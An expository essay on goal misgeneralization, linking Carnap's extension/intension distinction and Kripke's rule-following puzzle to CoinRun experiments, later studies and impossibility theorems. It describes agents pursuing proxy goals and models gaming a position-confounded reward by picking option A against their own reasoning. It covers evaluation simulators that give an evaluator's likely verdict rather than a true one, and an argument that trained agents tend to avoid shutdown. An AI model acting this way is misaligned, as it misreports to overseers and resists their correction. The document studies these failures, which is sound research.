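# Objectives that agree on every training case but differ in intension

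## Extension, intension and what a trained system learns to pursue

Developers train most modern artificial intelligence systems by putting them in many situations, scoring what they do, and letting an algorithm adjust them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scores cover only the situations that came up in training. In other situations, a system's behaviour depends on what it has learned to pursue, and more than one objective can fit the same scores. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system still acts competently in new situations but pursues an objective that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was in the same place throughout training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old place.

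Two phrases can apply to exactly the same things and still differ in meaning. The difference shows when we ask what they would apply to if the world were different. The philosopher and logician Rudolf Carnap used "extension" for the class of things a predicate applies to and "intension" for the property it expresses. He was writing about languages, so applying the distinction to trained objectives goes beyond his use of it and requires some care about which cases count as actual and which as merely possible.

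### Training by feedback

The simplest setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) acts in an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment passes to a new state $s'$. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each such transition. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action; in current systems it is usually a neural network. How good a policy is depends on its expected return, the average value of

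$$R(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma^{2}R(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\cdots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The algorithm plays many episodes and, after each batch, nudges the network towards the actions that led to more reward than expected.

The reward function is separate from the agent. Developers use it to compute scores during training and can discard it afterwards, since the finished policy runs without it. "Objective" can therefore mean either what scores a system or what the system pursues, and training does not guarantee that the two are the same.

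The algorithm uses only the rewards for transitions that occurred in training, not the reward function as a whole. Suppose a second function $R'$ returns the same rewards as $R$ on every one of those transitions. If $R'$ replaces $R$ and the random seed stays the same, the algorithm will do the same arithmetic and produce the same policy. Two such objectives are training-coextensive, which means that they evaluate every training case identically. A training case is a situation the system met in training, together with its feedback.

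### Carnap's method

Carnap, in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), defines two kinds of equivalence between predicates. Two predicates are equivalent if they hold of the same individuals. They are L-equivalent, where L stands for "logically", if their equivalence follows from the semantic rules of the language alone. Equivalent predicates have the same extension, and L-equivalent predicates have the same intension. The extension of a sentence is its truth value, and its intension is the proposition it expresses.

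Carnap uses state-descriptions to make "follows from the rules alone" exact. For every atomic sentence of the language, a state-description contains either that sentence or its negation, but not both, and it contains no other sentences. It completely describes one way things could be. A sentence is L-true if it holds in every state-description. So predicates $P$ and $Q$ have the same extension if $\forall x(Px \equiv Qx)$ holds in the one state-description that fits the actual world, and the same intension if it holds in all of them.

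The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* gives the example of "human" and "featherless biped", which apply to the same beings but might not have. A toy language with two names, $a$ and $b$, and two predicates, $H$ for "human" and $F$ for "featherless biped", has four atomic sentences ($Ha$, $Hb$, $Fa$, $Fb$) and hence $2^4 = 16$ state-descriptions. The predicates match on $a$ in eight of these, and on both $a$ and $b$ in four. If one of those four describes the actual world, $H$ and $F$ have the same extension. They still have different intensions, because their extensions differ in the other twelve state-descriptions.

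Later logicians replaced state-descriptions, which are sets of sentences, with possible worlds. On this approach, the intension of a predicate is a function that takes a world and returns the class of things that satisfy the predicate there. The inputs to the function are called its indices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, traces the idea to Carnap's suggestion that intensions can be identified with functions on state-descriptions, and quotes David Lewis's 1970 proposal to call such functions "Carnapian intensions".

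We have to choose which indices to admit. Carnap at first admitted every way of assigning truth and falsehood to the atomic sentences. If "bachelor" and "married" are both primitive predicates, they can then vary independently, so some state-descriptions contain married bachelors. In 1952 he suggested adding meaning postulates, which rule those state-descriptions out. Two predicates can differ in intension over the larger set of state-descriptions and agree over the smaller one. Whether two trained objectives differ in intension likewise depends on which indices we admit.

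### Coin, Wall and Coin-91

The coin in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues built to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have not seen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a game in which the agent's character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed positive amount for collecting the coin, and a level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically unlimited.

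Consider three objectives for this game:

- Coin: touch the coin.
- Wall: touch the right-hand wall.
- Coin-91: touch the coin and, if 91 is prime, also the wall.

Each objective is a rule for judging what an agent does in a level. In an ordinary level the coin lies against the wall, so, idealizing slightly, an agent touches both or neither.

| Level | Place of the coin | Status of the level | The agent touches | Coin | Wall | Coin-91 |
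|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at the wall | training | coin and wall | met | met | met |
| 2 | at the wall | training | neither | not met | not met | not met |
| 3 | halfway along | run after training | wall only | not met | met | not met |
| 4 | halfway along | run after training | coin only | met | not met | met |
| 5 | above the start | never run | coin only | met | not met | met |

Coin and Wall agree on levels 1 and 2, and they would agree on a hundred thousand more of the same kind, but they disagree as soon as someone moves the coin. Coin and Coin-91 agree in every row of the table and in every row that anyone could add. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the clause about the wall never applies, whatever the level's layout.

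The two rules still differ in meaning. Understanding Coin-91 requires the concept of a prime number, and a person who wrongly believes that 91 is prime will apply the two rules differently. As reward functions, however, they are identical, because a reward function is a mapping from transitions to numbers, and Coin and Coin-91 yield the same mapping.

### Three gaps

Between the training record and the full content of an objective there are three gaps, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

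The training–actual gap lies between the cases a system met in training and all the cases it ever meets. Coin and Wall differ in this gap, at levels 3 and 4. Two predicates that match on a sample but differ in the rest of the population have different extensions, so distinguishing them doesn't require possible worlds. Ordinary goal misgeneralization already occurs at this gap. When somebody moves a coin and an agent runs past it, the low score is a fact about the actual world. "Same extension, different intension" describes such a case correctly only if one treats the training set as the whole of the actual world.

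The actual–possible gap is the difference between everything that happens and everything that could happen. If nobody had ever moved the coin, Coin and Wall would always have had the same extension and no score would have distinguished them, but they would still have required different things in level 5. A developer judging a system before its release cannot ignore this gap, because the actual cases are not yet complete and depend partly on the developer's decision.

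The possible–content gap remains even when two objectives agree in every possible case. Coin and Coin-91 are cointensional, so any difference between them is hyperintensional, meaning a difference in content finer than any difference in intension. Carnap met the same problem in sentences about what people believe. Sameness of intension was too coarse for these sentences, so he proposed a stricter relation, intensional isomorphism. More levels would not help here, because the two objectives give the same verdict on every level.

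Even if the standard failure is a plain difference in extension, intensions are useful because they let us treat each environment, here each level, as an index. An objective is then a function from levels to verdicts on what an agent does in them, and training reveals the function's value at some of those levels. Let $T$ be the set of training levels, $A$ the set of levels that are ever run and $P$ the set of possible levels, with $T \subseteq A \subseteq P$. Two objectives are training-coextensive if they agree throughout $T$, coextensive if they agree throughout $A$, and cointensional if they agree throughout $P$. All three comparisons use the same definition of agreement, which applies to levels nobody has built yet as well as to existing ones.

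Using the notation also requires deciding what belongs in $P$. CoinRun's own generator always puts the coin at the far right, so if $P$ contains only the levels it can produce, Coin and Wall are cointensional, just like Coin and Coin-91. Coin and Wall differ in intension only if $P$ also includes levels from a modified generator.

Machine-learning researchers have arrived at a similar construction without Carnap's vocabulary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares a true goal with a proxy goal one level at a time. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The converse is not required, because the paper is concerned with whether training in that level discourages pursuit of the proxy. The parallel with Carnap is imperfect, since levels 1 and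 3 can both exist on the same disk, whereas Carnap's indices are alternative ways for the whole world to be.

### The CoinRun study

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable spot. The agents could still get past the obstacles. They sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level. Writers on AI safety had discussed this kind of failure in theory for some years, and Koch and colleagues present theirs as the first empirical demonstration.

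They reported their failure rates as a plot. Exact figures for a repeat of the experiment come from Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, who trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with displaced coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. That sounds like a respectable score for Coin until one sees the comparison: a crude program that only ever moves right, jumps right or drops right got the coin 55.50% of the time. Most coins lie somewhere near the path of anything that travels rightwards. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points plausibly reflect the trained agent's skill at not dying, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. A score on displaced coins therefore says little about the objective without such a baseline. (Their figures also differ from those in the original plot, because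 the two teams used different baselines.)

Armstrong and colleagues then tested their own proprietary algorithm. It collected images from 50 displaced-coin levels, without any reward, and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to Coin and Wall. A person then chose between two pictures, one for each candidate. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time, compared with 65.42% for an agent that maximized the average of the two candidates with no human choice. The result comes from a single game and the company's own method, but it shows that little information was missing, since one binary choice picked out Coin when no number of the original training levels could have done so.

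Displaced coins in training can supply it too. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, then tested them with the coin placed at random in every level. They counted failures of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from failures of objective, in which it misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. Failures of objective became rarer as the share of levels with displaced coins grew, and displacing the coin in 2% of levels cut them to roughly a third.

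Logically, one training level with a displaced coin is enough to distinguish Coin from Wall, because the two are then no longer training-coextensive. But if only 2% of training levels have displaced coins, an agent that follows Wall loses at most 2% of the available reward, and an imperfect training process may never correct so small a loss. Exact agreement on the training cases is therefore sufficient but not necessary to leave the choice of objective open.

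Wall may not be the right name for what these agents pursued. In the 2022 revision of their paper, usually cited as Langosco et al., Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent whose objective was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward to help train the policy but does not choose actions, behaved differently. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence or absence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy thus fits "move right", while the critic fits "be at the wall". Wall, as defined above, requires only a touch, so passing through does not violate it, but the result still shows that two parts of one network, trained together on the same levels, can generalize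 differently. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the same behaviour as the agent navigating to the coin's original location, which also fits the ordinary levels.

### Early definitions of the failure

Koch and colleagues define the failure for reinforcement learning. A developer trains an agent on a reward function $R$ and deploys it under changed conditions. The agent fails in this sense if it earns little reward under $R$ because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other function $R'$, which is its behavioural objective. They do not assume that anything inside the agent represents $R'$. An agent has a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. This requirement rules out trivial candidates, such as a reward for doing exactly what the policy does.

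"Appears to optimize" is vague, so the 2022 version tries to quantify it by comparing two explanations of an observed path. In one, the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward function on a given list, with occasional random errors. In the other, it comes from a device, a fixed table that maps each observation to an action. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the agent explanation makes the path more probable. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to an outdated goal location came from an agent, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered because the capability had failed. By the paper's own account, a useful list of objectives, with prior probabilities, is hard to write down, and the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

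Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop the restriction to reinforcement learning. They call a goal consistent with a model's behaviour in some setting if one can view that behaviour as pursuing the goal well. Train goals are those consistent with behaviour in training, and test goals are those consistent with behaviour in the test setting. In CoinRun, Coin and Wall are both train goals, but only something like Wall is a test goal.

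Shah and colleagues, unlike Koch and colleagues, require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count a model as capable if a little extra tuning would get it to perform well. For example, an agent might run past a coin on a high ledge because it has never learned to jump that far. It earns no reward and heads purposefully for the wall, so Koch and colleagues' definition could include it, but under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a failure of capability.

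One of their examples involves no reward. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked dialogues that showed it evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the values of the unknowns. Every expression in the dialogues contained exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The intended objective was to ask for what is unknown, but the model's behaviour fitted a different objective, to ask at least one question. Both objectives were consistent with all ten dialogues.

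Another example shows that the goals need not agree exactly in training. An agent trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Its training included evidence that shields earn no reward in themselves, but preferring shields had worked well enough.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set $G_T$ to describe which goals training leaves open. The set contains every reward function under which the action the trained agent would choose in each state it visited during training has the highest expected reward. In the paper's CoinRun example, $G_T$ includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

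Membership in $G_T$ is a weaker condition than training-coextensiveness. A function that gives five points for the coin and one that gives a single point both belong to the set, although they assign different values to every success. If ties count as highest, the function that gives zero points for everything also belongs.

Krakovna and Kramar use the set to estimate how likely a trained agent is to avoid shutdown. They assume that training picks a goal from $G_T$ uniformly at random, and they consider a new state in which the agent can either shut down or carry on. For any reward function in the set that favours shutdown, they swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent could keep returning. Repeated visits to that state now outweigh a single visit to the shutdown state, so the altered function favours carrying on. They argue that it still belongs to $G_T$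 because both states were absent from training. With $n$ suitable states to swap, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

The argument requires non-negative rewards, a high discount factor, and a new state from which the agent cannot return to any training state. It also seems to require an unlisted assumption, that the agent cannot reach the swapped states from the training states. Otherwise a large reward placed there could change which action is best in training. The uniform draw is the weakest assumption, and the CoinRun results are evidence against it. Agents trained on ordinary levels ended up heading right rather than pursuing a random member of the set.

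All these definitions identify an objective by the scores it assigns or the behaviour that satisfies it, as does a causal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Under any of them, Coin and Wall can count as different goals, but Coin and Coin-91 count as the same goal.

### Experiments of 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments show that the 2% figure from CoinRun does not apply to every environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Under standard training, the agents kept pursuing the proxy until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third.

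Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which objectives agents learn in training. They trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, in one or two stages, and then offered them 276 pairings of objects. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, and preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. Shape usually counted for more than colour. But colour counted for more in one of the mazes of Koch and colleagues, where agents that had learned to seek a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Which feature counts for more evidently depends on details of the set-up.

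Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar tested a language-model counterpart of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (August 2026). They trained models on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the right answer was always option A, so "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same reward. When they then shuffled the options, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the answers right, compared with 82% when it had been trained with shuffled options. Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning but still chose A. The larger Qwen2.5 models, trained on the same questions with the same reward, mostly kept solving the problems.

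## The view that training fixes only agreement on the cases seen

Mishra and colleagues trained models on the same questions with the same reward, but the models learned to do different things, so the questions and the reward did not determine what the models learned. A sceptic about training holds that this is always true. On this view, feedback on a finite set of cases can push a system to agree with the intended objective on those cases, but what the system does elsewhere depends on something besides the feedback.

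The best-known argument for this kind of view is about people and the words they use. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) as his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule.

### Plus and quus

Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. A teacher asks for 68 + 57, and this person answers 125. Kripke brings in a sceptic who objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

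$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. The number 57 is only an example, since anybody has done only finitely many sums and some limit of this kind always exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* points out that 125 can be correct both as the sum of 68 and 57 and as the answer that fits what this person has meant by "plus". The sceptic doubts only the second. If each pair of numbers counts as a case, plus and quus, like Coin and Wall, agree on every case so far and disagree on others.

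It is hard to dispute that a list of past sums is not enough evidence to tell whether the person who wrote it was adding or quadding. Kripke's sceptic goes further and claims that no fact makes the person an adder rather than a quadder. The sceptic grants the person perfect recall, so the argument does not depend on poor memory. Nor does it depend on missing data, since the sceptic also grants access to every fact about the person's mind and behaviour that could bear on the question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. If the person still cannot cite anything that made "plus" mean addition, the sceptic concludes that nothing did. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, describes this as a move from a challenge about what speakers know to a challenge about what there is to know.

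The case for the stronger claim works by elimination, as Boghossian explains in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989). Past use fits both functions, and no feeling or mental image that accompanies the word determines which one the person meant. The sceptic argues that an explicit instruction doesn't settle it either. Suppose the person learned to add $x$ and $y$ by counting out $x$ marbles, then $y$ more, pushing the heaps together and counting the lot. By "count" the person may have meant "quount", which matches counting only for small heaps. The sceptic can give the same reply to any further instruction that explains "count".

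*A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* (Guardo, 2023) argues that covering more cases does not help either. It cites a footnote in which Kripke says that the puzzle would remain even if the person had thought of every sum in advance. One of Guardo's examples, modelled on Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", is a function called grus, which equalled the sum in the past and equals 5 from now on. Answering 56 + 56 a hundred times does not rule out grus. The counterpart in CoinRun is an objective to touch the coin until a certain date and the wall after that. If the date counts as part of the case, no case ever comes up twice, and training cannot cover them all.

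Kripke called the conclusion that words mean nothing "insane and intolerable". In the solution he attributes to Wittgenstein, we may say that people mean addition by "plus" if their answers agree often enough with their community's.

The sceptical view of training requires only the claim about evidence, that the training record does not show what an agent will do in new cases. When Koch and colleagues moved the coin, their agent ran past it. The finished network already determined that behaviour, whether or not anyone tested it.

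### The reply from dispositions

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, and many have answered Kripke's sceptic by appealing to dispositions. In Guardo's formulation, a person means addition by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers, the person is disposed under certain conditions to answer with their sum. A quadder would be disposed to answer 5 to 68 + 57, so a quadder differs from an adder even if the question never comes up. Such a disposition has the form of an intension, since it assigns an answer to every possible question, not only those people have asked.

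The sceptic's first answer is that a person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that the person would die before reading them. Let skaddition be the function that equals the sum wherever the person has any disposition to add, and 5 everywhere else. The person's dispositions fit addition and skaddition equally well. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that could never happen. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay on the way there. Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any change in its nature, whereas a person who added those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that a person with such a brain would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody infers that the person has the potential to be world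 champion. Kripke himself commented that someone with an enlarged brain might go insane, or might start to quadd.

This problem is less serious for many trained networks than for people. A CoinRun agent takes an image of fixed size, and its weights determine an action, or a probability for each action, for every image it could receive. We can therefore say what the agent would do in level 5 without imagining a larger network. The problem returns when the intended rule covers inputs of any length, as addition does.

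The other difficulty is that people make mistakes. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong, but if Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means, then Smith means some other function, for which 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren proposes counting only stable dispositions in normal situations, when the person is sober and clear-headed and the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero as they answer more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who means a quus-like function and keeps getting it wrong could show the same pattern. To exclude that person, Warren would have to include in his description of a normal situation that the speaker means addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Kripke also objects that a speaker's dispositions determine only what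 they will answer, not what they ought to answer given what they mean.

Kripke applied the point about mistakes to machines in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) expounds in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Every physical calculator eventually breaks down, so its outputs fit multiplication no better than they fit "nultiplication", which gives the product for inputs below some enormous number and zero for the rest. Saying that the machine would give the product if it did not malfunction does not help, because malfunctioning is not a physical property. A device malfunctions only relative to a program that somebody takes it to be running, and a breakdown for a multiplier may be correct operation for something else. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026), published in *Principia*, gives a version of this argument and contends that no physical thing follows a mathematical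 rule in virtue of its physical properties alone.

A designer's intentions determine which function a pocket calculator computes, but they do not determine which objective a trained agent has learned to pursue. The designers of a CoinRun agent intended Coin, so they count it as a malfunction when the agent runs past the coin, even though the agent works perfectly by the standard of Wall.

### Agents as maps from interventions to policies

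Friedl, Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens proved a mathematical counterpart to the sceptical view in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They study how to train a system to report what it believes, including its beliefs about matters its developers cannot check. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the system's best guess. For a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the two coincide, so rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to train honesty.

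They describe an environment by a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. Some variables belong to the environment, one is the agent's decision, and one is the utility that scores it. An intervention, written $\sigma$, replaces the probabilities that govern one or more of the variables. In one of their examples, an agent answers questions about the weather from a station's report, and an intervention on the wind measurement jams the station's gauge so that it always shows "no wind". A well-informed agent whose score depends on the real wind would ignore the gauge and infer the wind from the other readings.

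An agent, in this framework, is more than a policy. It is a map

$$\Gamma : I_{\mathcal M} \to \Pi_{\mathcal M}$$

from the set $I_{\mathcal M}$ of all interventions on the environment $\mathcal M$ to the set $\Pi_{\mathcal M}$ of policies. For every way in which the environment could change, $\Gamma$ gives the policy the agent would then follow. Friedl and colleagues do not mention Carnap, but the map has the form of an intension, with interventions as indices. It is also a dispositional account of an agent, because it includes policies for interventions that nobody will ever carry out.

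Objectives fit the same pattern. A utility function $U$ picks out, for each $\sigma$, the set of policies that are optimal under that intervention, which we can write $\mathrm{Opt}_U(\sigma)$. Let $S$ be the set of interventions available in training. The training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and another utility function $\tilde U$ if

$$\mathrm{Opt}_U(\sigma) = \mathrm{Opt}_{\tilde U}(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S.$$

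Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. Two objectives can meet the condition without giving equal scores, since doubling every score leaves the best policies unchanged. But the condition is stricter than membership in Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible set. A function that scores everything zero can belong to that set, but it normally fails this condition because it makes every policy optimal.

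They define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent's policies are optimal for the training objective $U$ on every training intervention but, on some new interventions, are optimal for another function $\tilde U$ and very suboptimal for $U$. "Very suboptimal" means that the expected utility falls far short of the best achievable, though they set no fixed threshold.

### The impossibility results

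Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent whose policies are optimal for $U$ throughout $S$. Suppose that the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and some $\tilde U$, and that under at least one intervention outside $S$, every policy optimal for $\tilde U$ is very suboptimal for $U$. Then the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises. To prove this, take an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ under every intervention. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for $U$ throughout $S$, so the strategy may output it. But under the intervention outside $S$, it is very suboptimal for $U$.

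Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. The agent can therefore get a perfect score in training either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would say. These two policies give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

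| Code | Used in training | Correct | Engineer's label | Answer by correctness | Answer by engineer's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | yes | yes | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious bug | yes | no | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Subtle bug | no | no | correct | incorrect | correct |

An agent that follows the last column is an evaluation simulator. It answers with the evaluator's best guess, whether the evaluator is a person or some other mechanism.

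Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict the mistakes, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer who always passes code with a certain kind of fault rewards the agent for passing it too. The feedback then distinguishes the two objectives and favours the wrong one. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the most probable label can still be the true one. The result holds for almost all environments of a restricted kind, in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its score.

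Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under an intervention outside $S$. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are optimal throughout $S$ may then output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof applies Lemma 1 to two utility functions, one that rewards the true answer and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator.

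Calling this misgeneralisation is odd, because the engineer's labels determine the reward. If the agent were scored the same way on subtle bugs, the simulator would get full marks and the honest agent would lose points. The simulator satisfies the objective used to score it, but departs from the one the developers had in mind, which happened to match the scores while the engineer was right.

### What "may" means in the theorems

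The conclusion rests mostly on the assumption of indifference. If a strategy may output any agent that is optimal in training, and one such agent is a simulator, then the strategy may output a simulator. The proof of Theorem 5.2 shows that such a simulator exists even when the evaluator is perfect in training. It doesn't show how probable that output is, so "may" could mean once in a million runs or nearly every time.

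A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", the algorithm may output either. The "may" expresses the developers' ignorance, because the same framework treats the algorithm as a function that returns exactly one trained agent for a given initial agent and dataset.

So the theorems support the claim about evidence but not the claim that there is no fact. They presuppose facts of the kind that dispositionalists appeal to, because every agent in the framework has a definite policy under every intervention. A developer who knew enough about the algorithm could avoid the conclusion without changing any training case. The abstract of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the broader claim that no strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. That claim follows from the theorem only if developers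 who rely on such feedback cannot know which of the successful agents their algorithm favours.

Several views of training reject or avoid this premise. One holds that the learner's prior assumptions, such as a preference for simple functions, favour some successful agents over others, and that developers can study this bias. Another holds that training reinforces whichever feature actually caused the rewarded behaviour, even if a second feature always accompanied it. Jerry Fodor disputed the corresponding claim about natural selection. Varying the training environments addresses ambiguity but not indifference, since each intervention added to $S$ can separate two objectives that agreed before. Training on descriptions and reasons gives the learner more than verdicts on cases. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest research on feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's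 internal workings and so do not depend on behaviour alone.

The CoinRun results count against Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw, and they show how much the assumption matters here too. Ordinary levels don't distinguish Coin from Wall, so the lemma permits either outcome for an indifferent strategy, but the actual training process evidently favored one.

### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, treating a model's training data as its finite history of use. High accuracy on further examples, even ones chosen to be unlike the training data, does not establish that the model has acquired the rule, because it adds only finitely many cases. The paper also considers Kripke's appeal to a community. Speakers take part in a continuing practice in which others correct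 them, whereas a benchmark tests a model against a fixed set of cases and judgements.

In October 2026 they reported tests of addition. They trained small models on 50,000 sums with operands of up to $n$ digits, then tested them on longer operands, counting an answer as right only if every digit was right. Some models received extra structure. Those with "numerical features" received an encoding of each number's value in the input, with additional training signals to make them use it. Those with "digit columns" received position labels that line up units with units and tens with tens.

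| Model | $n$ | Extra structure | Up to $n$ digits | $n+1$ or $n+2$ | $n+3$ or $n+4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | none | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | none | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | numerical features | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | none | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | numerical features | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
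| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | digit columns | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | none | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | numerical features | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

The digit columns contain no procedure for carrying, yet they raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest sums from zero to about a third. Barman and colleagues conclude that the added bias largely determines how the model extends its training examples. The models tested were small and had no tools, so the results are weak evidence of what larger systems can calculate.

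That result partly supports the sceptic. Training on sums of up to 20 digits did not determine what the model would do with 24, since changing the model's design changed the outcome. But the design's effect was predictable, which counts against a cruder scepticism that treats training as nothing more than the cases. The impossibility theorems assume indifference, and that assumption describes training poorly when someone knows which designs help.

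### Mistakes and different rules

The wrong sums cannot by themselves show whether the models learned a quus-like rule instead of addition. As Kripke's discussion of error shows, a wrong sum is a mistake if the model was adding, but may be a correct result if it was doing something else. The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation does not settle the question either, as long as it sets no limit on the alternative objective, because for any policy one can write down a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does. Under that function, a model that produces nonsense for 31-digit numbers performs perfectly.

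Koch and colleagues require an attributed objective to help predict behaviour, which deals with this difficulty. "Move right" meets this requirement for the CoinRun agents because it predicts where they went. For the addition tests to show something comparable, a rival rule, such as adding only the last $n$ digits, would have to predict the wrong answers. Barman and colleagues scored whole answers as right or wrong, so their scores cannot show whether the wrong answers fit such a rule.

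*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests another way to tell a failure of competence from a wrong goal. Improving an agent's model of its surroundings should reduce failures caused by a poor model, but it may make things worse if the goal is wrong, because the agent will pursue that goal more effectively. By this test, the digit columns point towards a failure of competence, since help with lining up the digits brought the answers closer to addition. However, the columns were there during training, so they may have changed which rule the model learned as well as how well it could apply it.

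*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice. In the addition tests, for example, Barman and colleagues acknowledge that a longer sum tests both whether a model can represent longer numerals and whether it can apply the procedure to them. They trained a simple classifier to recover the last digit of the sum from the internal activity of Llama-3.2-1B. It succeeded 12.7% of the time in the plain model, hardly better than guessing, and 84.8% of the time in the model with numerical features. Accuracy on longer sums still collapsed, so better internal information was not enough, but this does not show that the model could represent the longer numerals.

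Lucie-7B's accuracy fell from 98.60% to 13.60% with one or two extra digits, which is too sharp a drop for a constant rate of slips to produce. A person who adds correctly but occasionally slips will get long sums wrong more often than short ones, but their accuracy will decline gradually as the sums get longer. Something changed at the edge of the trained range, though this could have been how the model handles unfamiliar lengths rather than a switch to another rule.

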